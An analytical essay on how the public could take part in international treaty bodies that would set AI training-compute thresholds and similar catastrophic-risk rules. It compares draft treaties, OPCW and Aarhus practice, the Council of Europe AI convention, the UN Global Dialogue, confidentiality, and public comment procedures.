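# Public participation in international treaty bodies on catastrophic technology risk

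## What treaty bodies decide and where the public could come in

States that conclude a treaty on a dangerous technology seldom settle every rule in its text. They write down the main duties and set up treaty bodies to carry out the treaty and make later decisions. Some of these bodies consist of government delegates, and others of specialists who assess risks and propose or make technical decisions. Public participation here means the ways people outside governments and expert staffs learn about these decisions, comment on them, discuss them or help make them.

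Proposals for treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens have made public participation more pressing, because an accident with either technology could harm people in countries that played no part in developing it. No treaty that caps AI development is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published several drafts, most of which name the body that would set the cap.

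### How a lower threshold becomes a binding rule

The usual tool in these drafts is a threshold, a measurable limit above which the treaty's rules apply. For AI, the drafters mostly measure the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and official monitoring of runs above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses human abilities. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August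 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would forbid another run of that size.

The limit is on computation, as a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a finished model can do, but no one can predict that with confidence before training. According to a 2024 estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. To hold the permitted capability constant, the limit after n years would have to be 10²⁴ / 3ⁿ, which is about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at once.

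Suppose a treaty's experts want to lower the limit to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A second version of the MIRI draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets out a process for this through an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. The process starts in the technical secretariat, the permanent staff, which has divisions for areas such as chip tracking, research controls and technical reviews. Its Director-General puts the proposal to the executive council, which has 15 member states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the full membership elects for two-year terms. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes, and the change passes if a majority of the members present and voting support it. Since ten members make a quorum, a change could pass with six votes.

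The conference of the parties, the meeting of all member states, ranks above the council. It meets at least once a year, gives each state one vote, and sets overall policy. It also revises the treaty's annexes on the council's recommendation. Changing the training threshold would therefore require a vote of all member states if negotiators put it in an annex, but only the council's approval if they put it in the technical definitions. Once a new limit is adopted, each government must stop anyone in its jurisdiction from training above it.

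Some treaties and proposals also have expert bodies and subsidiary bodies. An expert body consists of specialists who assess risks and propose or take technical decisions. Under the MIRI draft, the secretariat's own staff would do this work. A subsidiary body does a defined job under the main organs, such as reviewing laboratory safety or organising public hearings, and reports to them.

### Facts and values in a single number

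A figure such as 3 × 10²³ FLOP depends on two judgements, even though it looks like a technical finding. The first is how dangerous a model of that size would be, and the second is how much danger is acceptable and who has to live with it.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for the Canadian think tank CIGI, is built around this division. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, those with manageable risk would need a licence, and those with tolerable risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could develop the rest until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. A scientific commission would assess how risky a type of system is, and a political council would set the boundaries between tiers.

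Let p(T) be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the treaty allows training up to T, and let r be the highest yearly chance that society will accept. The threshold is then the largest T for which p(T) ≤ r. Evaluations of models and data on computation can help estimate p, but no experiment can determine r. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggested looking at other hazardous industries, and noted that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage in a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. But a reactor accident mostly harms a region, whereas the AI catastrophes they had in mind could kill millions or even billions of people, which is a reason to set r much lower. They also wanted the council to weigh the systems' possible benefits, such as faster medical advances, which could justify a higher r.

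A single r also does not show how gains and risks are distributed. A company and its home country may collect most of the gains from a large model while people everywhere bear the risk. For this reason, Cass-Beggs and colleagues included in their principles that a globally representative process should decide on risks to all of humanity, and that the interests of future generations should count.

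In practice the two judgements are hard to separate, because p is so uncertain. The CIGI proposal would have experts produce a reasonable range of estimates and regulators act on the most conservative ones. That may well be sensible, but it is a choice about which mistake to prefer, made within what looks like the scientific half of the decision. The burden of proof raises the same difficulty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions. Luca Righetti recommended tests that would persuade policymakers and the public beyond doubt that a model is dangerous enough to justify measures such as a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety. A model with ambiguous test results would go ahead under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and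 Wasil's, even if everyone agreed on the results.

Scholefield and colleagues found starting thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in four proposals for international agreements, a 10,000-fold range. The thresholds differ partly because the proposals attach different duties to models that exceed them, and probably also because the drafters had different views of how much caution was proper. Machine learning specialists have no special authority on how much caution is proper.

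The public's claim to be heard is therefore stronger on r, the burden of proof and the distribution of risk than on p. But the two cannot be wholly separated, because people can hardly judge whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of how large it is and how sure the experts are.

### Which public, and how large a part

The general public is everyone a decision may affect. A stakeholder is an organised participant other than a state, such as a campaign group, a company or a university. An observer is a stakeholder or non-member state that the treaty body admits to its meetings without a vote. International organisations deal mostly with stakeholders. For example, GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) records that civil society and the private sector joined the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention.

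Admitted organisations have limited power. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, called the UN's Economic and Social Council "civil society heaven" because more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations held consultative status there, yet only a member state could propose treaty text. Stakeholders also do not represent the public as a whole, since most people belong to no organisation that follows such questions. Stakeholders have staff, funds and settled positions, and a company planning a large training run has an obvious interest in where the threshold is set.

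Participation also comes in degrees, as the example of lowering the threshold shows. The public is *informed* if the secretariat publishes the proposed figure, the evidence for it and the outcome. It is *consulted* if anyone can send in views on the draft before the vote and officials have to take these into account. People *deliberate* when they study the evidence, question experts and argue with one another before reaching a view, as members of a citizens' assembly do. They *decide* only if their own vote, or that of delegates they choose for the purpose, settles the figure. None of the drafts below would put a threshold to a public vote.

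Timing limits how the public could take part. Under the rules on If Anyone Builds It, the council has a day to find consensus before it votes. Any comment period would have to come earlier, while the secretariat was still working on its proposal, and the article on the agency's organs doesn't provide for one. Frequent revisions would also leave less time for consultation. Scholefield and colleagues quote a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A yearly review leaves time for a consultation of some weeks and perhaps for an assembly. If revisions came every two months, one round of comments would barely close before the next opened, and the public might do better to advise on r, which should change more slowly than the number that depends on it.

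### Wilson's proposal of 2013

Grant Wilson's 2013 article in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, predates all of the AI drafts and contains a much fuller plan for public participation. It proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Wilson was a professional associate, announced the article on its website and added two non-technical summaries by Wilson.

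The plan centres on a "body of experts" with general regulatory authority in all member states. Wilson took the US Environmental Protection Agency as one possible model. The body could require permits and reports, set laboratory safety rules, restrict products or ban a technology outright. It would act once the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level. Developers could then have to rebut those grounds before continuing. Wilson gave the example of swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found grounds for concern, states would have to regulate the robots, or even prohibit them until further research was done.

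Wilson wanted this body to include scientists, lawyers, government authorities, civil society representatives and other experts, with a fair geographic spread. The civil society members would tell their colleagues what level of risk society considers acceptable and ask whether a technology would have undesirable effects on society. The article also requires special qualifications in at least one of the three fields. If that requirement applies to the civil society seats too, far fewer people could fill them.

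States would keep final authority in two ways. Changing the treaty would need a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties. Here Wilson pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, whose members can cut the permitted output of harmful substances by a two-thirds vote. States could also override an expert decision by a simple or two-thirds majority, but the decision would stand unless they did. Under the MIRI route, by contrast, a new threshold takes effect only if the council accepts it. Public input before the expert decision matters more under Wilson's system, because the decision can take effect without a vote by governments.

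The article then adds public participation over and above the civil society seats. Wilson argued that these technologies raise ethical, religious, political and economic questions as well as questions of safety, and that what counts as an "acceptable" hazard or as "reasonable grounds for concern" should depend heavily on how society sees the risks. The plan has these parts:

- **A subsidiary body for public views.** It would organise major public events, compile data on what people think and present these to the experts and the member states. The civil society members of the expert body "should strongly advocate" for the positions that emerge.
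- **A duty to consider.** The treaty would oblige the experts to take societal views into account in their decisions.
- **A period of public comment.** This would come before "major decisions that do not require urgent actions", and the experts would have to consider the public sentiment.
- **Observers.** Groups with a wide variety of interests would take part in drafting the treaty and in later conferences of the parties.
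- **Active information.** A communications body, perhaps under the same subsidiary body, would spread information on the technologies to all sectors of society, and each state would have to do so in the way that suits its culture. The minimum would be yearly reports on safety and on the legal obligations then in force.

Wilson also suggested either specialised national "science courts" or an international court to which citizens could bring disputes about catastrophic risks.

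The passage on comments is a single sentence, which exempts urgent and minor decisions. Wilson did not specify how long the comment period should last, how to judge urgency or who should judge it. The article does not provide for comment after an urgent decision. The lower computing threshold would certainly count as major. A routine yearly cut to keep pace with better algorithms could wait for comments, but a cut in response to a sudden 7.2-fold jump might not. Under Wilson's text, the experts themselves would presumably decide whether it could.

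Wilson's article argues for outside voices partly because experts have interests of their own. Wilson wrote that scientists who assess the risks of their own work may be swayed, perhaps without noticing, by pressure to make profits, achieve breakthroughs or outpace rivals. The example was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose scientists judged the safety of their own collider. This is a reason for the public to scrutinize the factual half of a decision too, but it does not show that the public would estimate p better. Independent scientists might be a more direct remedy.

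The plan is weaker in its reliance on civil society organisations to represent the public. Wilson left it to organisations "representing the public" to choose the format of the public dialogue, such as a conference or a series of town hall meetings, and relied on civil society members to carry the results into the expert body. Groups with strong views on a technology would therefore help decide how to consult the public and then present the results. The article does not explain how these organisations would come to represent people who are not their members.

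### The public's role in later drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and safety rules for those above 10²¹ FLOP. The member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency to adjust both limits, but Miotti did not explain how the member states and the agency would divide this work. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy AI at or above human level. Few decisions could involve a larger value judgement, but the draft does not provide for public consultation on it. The nearest provisions, protection for whistleblowers and a channel for developers to report dangers, serve people inside the industry.

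The CIGI proposal is for a framework convention. In *Beyond a piecemeal approach*, Villalobos and Maas describe this as a treaty that starts with general obligations and makes them specific through later agreements called protocols. Each protocol brings a new negotiation, so the public could have more than one opportunity to take part. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketched one possible protocol to foster worldwide reflection on future AI. In their safety protocol, the last function listed for the council that sets the risk tiers is "Conduct deliberative assemblies." They did not describe who would sit in these assemblies or what the council would have to do with the results. Even so, the idea links deliberation to the body that decides on values, as their own division of labour would suggest.

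Scholefield and colleagues ended their review with their own draft, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, the power to set and revise the threshold and to choose how to calculate it. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its development was paused. Technical agencies would therefore judge both how dangerous a model is and how much danger is acceptable. The treaty provisions give the public no role. As one preparatory step, Scholefield and colleagues recommended that citizens be able to report harm from AI. These reports would give the institutes evidence, but not the public's views on acceptable risk.

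The two versions of the MIRI draft differ in who holds power. In the If Anyone Builds It version, all member states vote in the conference and elect most of the council. The version by Scher and colleagues has no conference. The United States and China make up the initial council, and each can veto changes that the technical body proposes. The council may invite other states, but not members of the public, to join its discussions. The article on the organs gives the public no role in either version. Both versions let the Director-General change thresholds in an emergency and seek approval afterward.

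Rufo Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) addresses an earlier stage, when it is decided who writes the treaty. Guerreschi called for an open assembly of states, modeled on the process that produced the US constitution, and promised that the world's citizens would take part directly. However, the text gives a voting rule only for states, whose votes would at first depend on population and economic output. Guerreschi defended this weighting by pointing to the disparity in power between states and to the three billion people who are illiterate or lack internet access. But weighting by output gives rich countries extra votes, and these people live mostly in poor ones. A public consultation that relied on an online form would also miss many of them.

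| Draft | Who sets or changes the threshold | Formal role for the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 2013 | Expert body decides when a risk calls for action; states can override it | Comment before major, non-urgent decisions; public events; information; access to a court as one option |
| Miotti, 2023 | Yearly conference of states reviews; a future agency adjusts | None beyond protection for whistleblowers |
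| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Political council sets risk tiers; scientific commission assesses systems | "Deliberative assemblies", without further detail |
| Guerreschi, 2024 | No organ named | Direct participation in treaty-making promised, without a procedure |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | AI safety institutes | None in the treaty provisions; incident reports as a preparatory step |
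| MIRI, version on If Anyone Builds It | Secretariat proposes; council of 15 states approves | None in the article on the organs |
| MIRI, version by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Technical body proposes; the United States and China can each veto | None in the articles on the organs and on training limits |

The drafts with the most exact thresholds also have the least public participation, partly for the sake of speed. Scher and colleagues kept their council small because an agreement responds faster when fewer parties have to consent to a change, and they argued that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. That uncertainty can also be a reason for more public participation. If scientists cannot tell where the danger begins, the choice of a cautious threshold depends even more on how much risk people are willing to accept, and a council of two governments has no obvious way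 to find that out for the rest of the world.

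## Access to documents and meetings

People can comment on a proposed threshold only if they know about it, and they need some of the evidence to judge it. Most international organisations control access to this information through accreditation. A campaign group, university or company applies, and the member states vet it. Its representatives may then attend some meetings as observers and receive some of the documents. Everyone else has to rely on what the organisation puts on its website.

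### Accreditation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It has the same three main organs as the agency in the If Anyone Builds It draft, so its practice is a fair guide to the access observers might get under an AI treaty.

OPCW's *Amendment of Rule 33 of the Rules of Procedure* (2013) sets out the rules for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). An NGO must show that its work is relevant to the convention. OPCW's instructions for applicants, *Non-Governmental Organisations*, also require it to list activities or publications from the past 12 months and limit it to five attendees. The secretariat checks that the application is complete. The General Committee, on which delegates represent each region, then decides, and any member state may object.

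Accredited NGOs can sit in the public gallery during plenary sessions, unless the states close them, and receive non-confidential conference documents. After the governments' general debate, the NGOs share one hour at the podium and decide among themselves who speaks. They can also submit written statements for the OPCW website, leave papers on a table outside the hall and hold side events if a room is free. People without accreditation can watch the conference on a webcast.

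The vetting causes most of the trouble. Brenes Castro and Schieb, who led talks on the subject among the member states as ambassadors of Costa Rica and Germany, described its faults in *Report on the Consultations on Engagement with Civil Society* (2024). Governments sometimes decided only a week before the conference, which left NGO representatives almost no chance of getting a visa. Not every objecting state gave reasons, and the minutes did not always name the objectors. A rejected group learned only that its application had failed. Some governments argued that an objection in itself implies that a group's work is irrelevant to the convention. On that view, the relevance test puts no limit on objections. The CWC Coalition, an umbrella body of NGOs, complained in its statement *The Role of NGOs in Advancing the CWC* (2023) that the committee had rejected some groups for years although they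 met the test.

The talks produced one agreed reform, a timetable under which applications should close 16 weeks before the conference and the committee should decide on them at least eight weeks before it. Two states blocked the other two proposals, which would have made objecting states identify themselves and explain their reasons to the other members, and ended the yearly vetting of groups that the conference had already accepted. A year later, Roul and Sharma (2025), in *NGO Statement on Improving Interactions between Civil Society and the OPCW*, still complained that political considerations had kept out credible organisations.

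Even the groups that are admitted take part late in the process. Brenes Castro and Schieb cite the researcher Alexander Ghionis, who called NGO participation "symbolic rather than substantive" because delegates can hardly take the groups' views into account in negotiations held beforehand. The two ambassadors recommended meetings with civil society in the first half of the year, well ahead of the conference. The chemical industry depends less on the NGO hour because it has standing channels, such as a joint steering committee with the OPCW.

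Executive council meetings are harder to attend than the conference. Under OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), council meetings are open by default only to member states, including those without a council seat. The council may invite an NGO or an individual case by case, if an agenda item requires it. If the council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft copied these rules, accredited groups could watch the yearly conference but might miss the council's vote on a new threshold.

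Governments also discuss compliance in private. CBW Events, a website that chronicles meetings on chemical and biological weapons, gives the example of Libya, Russia and the United States, which missed the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons and had to brief the council on their progress in closed meetings.

### The Aarhus Convention and the Almaty Guidelines

Environmental law presumes the opposite, that documents and meetings are open unless there is a good reason to close them. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers public access to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to justice. Article 3(7) obliges each party to promote the convention's principles in international environmental decision-making, and in international organisations when they deal with environmental matters. In 2005 the parties met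 in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and adopted guidelines on how to do this, which are annexed to UNECE's *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention* (2005).

Under the Almaty Guidelines, anyone should be able to request environmental information from an international forum without stating an interest. The forum should answer as soon as possible, with the Aarhus Convention's one-month limit as a reference point. It should refuse only on specific, narrowly interpreted grounds, and should give its reasons in writing if the request was written. Affected people and interested groups should be able to attend meetings at all relevant stages, including those of subsidiary bodies. They should also be able to see the documents, circulate statements and speak. If a forum has to limit numbers, it should select participants by clear and objective criteria. Participation should take place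 "when options are still open", and the forum should take due account of the result in its decision.

The OPCW falls well short of this standard. Its General Committee rejects applicants without telling them why, its council excludes NGOs by default, and the speaking hour comes too late to affect much.

The Almaty Guidelines are recommendations, which governments should follow "to the extent appropriate" given each forum's procedures and resources. The binding duty, in Article 3(7) of the Aarhus Convention, is only to promote the convention's principles. It applies to the governments that have joined the convention, not to the organisations whose meetings they attend. A delegation could probably meet this duty by arguing for open meetings, even if it lost the vote.

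It is also unclear whether the guidelines would apply to a treaty on catastrophic technology. They extend to agreements whose decisions may significantly affect the environment, and the convention's definition of environmental information includes genetically modified organisms, so there is a reasonable case that they would apply to a treaty on engineered pathogens. The case is weaker for a treaty limiting training computation, which affects the environment mainly through the energy that data centres use. Negotiators who want the Almaty standard to apply to an AI treaty would do better to write it into the text.

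The same principles can help people participate in their own countries. IEEP, a European environmental policy institute, studied how Belgium applied the guidelines. It examined how Belgian authorities involved stakeholders in preparing negotiating positions and what Belgian delegations argued for abroad. A group that cannot get accredited or afford the trip may find its own government easier to reach than the treaty body.

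### How far international organisations have opened

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, measured the formal access of non-state actors to 298 bodies in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They drew the 50 organisations at random from a list of 182 sorted by region and issue area. They scored individual bodies, such as councils, committees and secretariats, because openness varies about as much within organisations as between them.

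They gave each arrangement for access a score from 0 to 4 for depth and another for range. Depth is how much outsiders may do, from nothing up to voting or lodging a legal complaint. Range is how wide a circle of outsiders qualifies. Two weights then adjust the sum. Permanence counts 1 for a lasting right and 0.5 for ad hoc access. The legal basis counts 1.5 for a treaty provision, 1 for secondary rules and 0.5 for a bureaucratic decision:

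score = (depth + range) × permanence × legal basis

A body's index is the average score of its arrangements. For example, NGOs with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can make statements at meetings (depth 3, range 2). A resolution makes this a lasting right, so both weights are 1 and the score is 5. The Council also had two weaker arrangements, which lowered its 2010 index to 2.4. The mean index for the whole sample was 0.8.

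Access was fairly low until about 1990 and then grew strongly. Nearly three quarters of the growth came from existing bodies that changed their rules. In 2010, human rights bodies were by far the most open, and security and finance bodies were the least. Eighty-six bodies across the sample, including the executive board of the International Monetary Fund, were still completely closed. Access also varied with a body's task. Bodies that monitored and enforced compliance were the most open, while decision-making bodies were the least open throughout, though they also opened considerably after 1990. A body that sets danger thresholds for AI would take decisions in a field close to security, and both features have been associated with low access.

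In Tallberg and colleagues' analysis, organisations opened where they needed outsiders' expertise or help and where more of their members were democracies, but stayed closed where governments feared for their sovereignty. The study found only limited support for the common view that access grew because a norm of participation had spread. An AI treaty body would badly need expertise, since developers know more about advanced models than most governments do. That need gives governments a reason to admit companies and researchers, but much less reason to admit groups that speak for the people exposed to the risk.

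The index measures formal rights, which can differ greatly from influence. The OPCW's NGO hour would score 3 for depth because groups can make statements in it, although Ghionis thought such participation largely symbolic. The data stop in 2010, but Qasasfeh (2026) has applied the same coding to 23 African organisations up to 2020.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. GPPi reconstructed the talks, partly from interviews with participants.

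Access narrowed as the work moved from study to drafting. Civil society, academics and companies belonged to the committee that explored options from 2019 to 2021, and could speak, submit texts and join its working groups. The Council then set up a new committee to write the treaty. Outsiders now needed observer status, and those without it could enter only if every member state consented. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry eventually took part, including some from Meta, Microsoft and IBM.

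These representatives could attend the plenary sessions, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. The group's documents were secret, so representatives could not easily consult their members about them. The committee circulated drafts for comment, but on such a tight schedule that NGOs often repeated their points in plenary to make sure delegates acknowledged them. The public saw a draft in February 2023, another in July 2023 and the final text in March 2024.

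Officials defended the closed group as faster and more candid. Governments' positions had leaked, which complicated the talks. Officials also said that civil society had changed their positions and the wording. GPPi credits NGOs with the duty to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with some language in the explanatory report. The NGOs criticised their exclusion and the lack of transparency. GPPi concludes that the closed drafting group went against the committee's own terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

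Officials have a point about candour, but NGOs had the least influence on the biggest questions. They wanted the treaty to bind companies by default and to cover national security, and they lost on both. Companies said little, and their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft, yet they got most of what they wanted because the leading governments already favoured broad principles without direct duties for firms. An open drafting group might well have produced the same treaty, but outsiders would have seen at the time which governments wanted the exemptions, and NGOs could have taken the argument to voters in those countries.

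Once the treaty is in force, its members will write the rules for its conference of the parties. The first states to ratify will therefore have the most say over how far observers can take part.

### The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has admitted far more people than the Council of Europe did, but the forum they were admitted to decides much less. In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They negotiated the details from January 2025 and adopted them by consensus as General Assembly resolution 79/325.

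*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by GPD, a digital rights group that followed the talks, compares successive drafts, which gave stakeholders very different roles. The first revision proposed a Dialogue with full stakeholder participation and an independent committee to help oversee the choice of panel members. The second gave governments more control over appointments and limited stakeholders to a single plenary segment of the Dialogue. The G77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not support that draft either. They stressed the primacy of member states and wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies.

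The third revision, of 24 June 2025, did more to strengthen the panel's independence. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it barred UN employees from the panel, allowed at most two members per nationality and required disclosure of conflicts of interest. None of the changes Digital Watch listed widened the stakeholders' role again.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and accounts of its size vary widely. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, citing the UN's website. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI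 Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries in its account of a talk by the two co-chairs straight after the meeting. Some of these figures may count registrations and others attendees.

Participants discussed the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety and human rights. Governments disagreed on the basics. EJIL: Talk! found that the G77 and China never mentioned human rights in their statement, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on them. Civil society groups held their own sessions around the Dialogue, including one by the Citizens' Track on AI Governance.

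Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs, but found that stakeholders had few chances to talk directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part. For the next Dialogue they asked the UN to:

- help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South;
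- tell speakers when they are on the list, and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead;
- give civil society organisations an adequate share of the speaking slots;
- hold online and regional consultations beforehand;
- find a way to take input from people who cannot attend or do not get to speak.

Visa problems and late notice also hinder NGOs at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These obstacles are easier to resolve than a dispute over who may draft a treaty.

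The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review in September 2027. They are the closest the process comes to a negotiated result, and the mandate describes them as a matter between governments. Stakeholders who want to influence them should probably act before the May meeting.

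### What has to stay secret

Military secrets, trade secrets and findings that would help an attacker should stay closed even if every government favours openness. The OPCW has a confidentiality policy that classifies sensitive data and sets procedures for breaches (OPCW, 2019). Without such protection, governments and firms would be reluctant to give inspectors the information they need.

Some AI trade secrets would also be dangerous to publish. Suppose a company found a method that saved as much computation as the transformer did. Experts would have to lower the treaty's computation threshold to about a seventh of its current level. They could fully justify the change by publishing the method, but then anyone could use it to train a more capable model on the chips they already had. If they published only the new threshold, the public would have to take it on trust, and rivals could still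 infer that a sevenfold gain was possible.

A similar problem arose in cryptography in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they restricted access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods. They also did not name the affected algorithms.

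In the statement, the companies urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for this encryption. The companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

This is enough for someone who runs a website, but it doesn't let anyone check how serious the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) cites two US notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the agency itself called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both may be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate, but outsiders cannot tell without the findings.

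Withholding the methods seems right here, because attackers could use them before most people have switched. The way the decision was made is harder to defend, because two companies and one government decided what the rest of the world would learn about flaws that affect internet users everywhere. A treaty body could at least make such choices under rules that all its members had accepted, and it could release part of the material.

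The simplest way to share a sensitive document is to publish a redacted summary. For a new threshold, the secretariat could publish the old and new figures, the experts' estimates of the risk under each, their confidence and any dissent, but leave out the technique. People can discuss how much risk is acceptable without knowing how the technique works. The summary should also state what is missing and on what grounds. Brenes Castro and Schieb suggested something similar for the OPCW, where a state that could not reveal why it objected to an NGO would at least have to say so. The Almaty Guidelines go further and encourage procedures that let the public have a refusal reviewed.

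The public still has to trust whoever writes the summary. A treaty body could therefore let a few public representatives, security-checked and bound to confidentiality, read the whole file and publish their opinion on whether the summary is fair. The OPCW's council could already invite such people under its rule on individuals. In Wilson's plan, the civil society members of the expert body would presumably see the same evidence as their colleagues.

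If governments could reject candidates for public representative without giving reasons, as they can reject NGOs at the OPCW, they could keep out their critics. Representatives cleared to read confidential documents also cannot discuss them with the people they represent. NGOs made this complaint about the secret drafts in the Council of Europe. Cleared representatives are better placed to check whether the experts' estimate of the risk is honest than to speak for the public on how much risk to accept.

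The treaty body could also delay release, since many secrets become less dangerous with time. It could set a release date whenever it classified a document, and give reasons if it wanted to extend the period. For a flaw in encryption, a sensible date would be when most users have switched to another system. Setting a date is harder for a more efficient training method, which would stay useful to anyone who wanted to evade the limit. But the method may not stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and once others have found the method, there is little left to protect. People who read the file years later can no longer affect the decision, but they can find out whether the summary was accurate and how far to trust the next one.

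## Public comment on draft expert decisions

A published summary of the evidence gives outsiders something specific to dispute, but it doesn't oblige the experts to consider their objections. A public comment period can add that duty. It gives anyone a fixed time to submit views on a published draft before the decision is made. Wilson asked for one in a single sentence and didn't specify how it would work. US agencies have used such a procedure since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, so there is plenty of experience of how it works and fails.

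### The steps and how long they take

Under the act, an agency that plans a binding rule must first publish a draft, except in some urgent cases. Early drafts were often short and vague, according to the research review *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019). Today they are usually complete documents that set out the agency's legal authority, reasoning and evidence, followed by the proposed text. Anyone can then send written comments until a set date. The agency considers them and issues a final rule, which binds the public much as a statute does.

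The agency doesn't have to change anything in response to comments. Yackee summarizes the law as giving the public a right to participate but no right to influence the result. Courts enforce the procedure, and since the 1970s they have required agencies to give adequate notice of the changes they are considering and to explain the final rule in full. Judges are more likely to strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond meaningfully to comments, though they generally defer to agencies on scientific and technical points.

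A treaty body that nobody can sue would not face this risk. Wilson's optional court for citizens could fill the gap, and so could the conference of the parties, if it refused to accept any new threshold without a written response to the comments.

The consultation on the British government's 2023 plan to phase out smoking and curb youth vaping shows how long the steps in a public consultation can take. The plan was for legislation rather than an expert decision, but officials had similar work to do. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* records that they published the plan on 4 October and opened the consultation on 12 October. It ran for eight weeks, until 6 December, and drew nearly 28,000 valid responses, according to a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2024). The government replied on 29 January 2024 and said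 which measures it would put into law.

| Step | Days in the British case | Cost of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a decision is coming | 8 | Only people who already follow the body take part |
| Draft with reasons and evidence | Written beforehand | Commenters have to guess what the experts think and cannot correct it |
| Time to comment | 56 | The experts miss facts and objections from outside their own circle |
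| Sorting of comments | 54, including the two steps below | Good arguments get lost among repeated ones |
| Written response | Included above | Nobody can tell whether officials considered the comments |
| Revised decision | Included above | The comments cannot change anything |

An international body would need extra time for translation. It could save time by setting a deadline for its own reply as well as for the comments. Yackee cites evidence that US agencies finish rules sooner when Congress sets a deadline.

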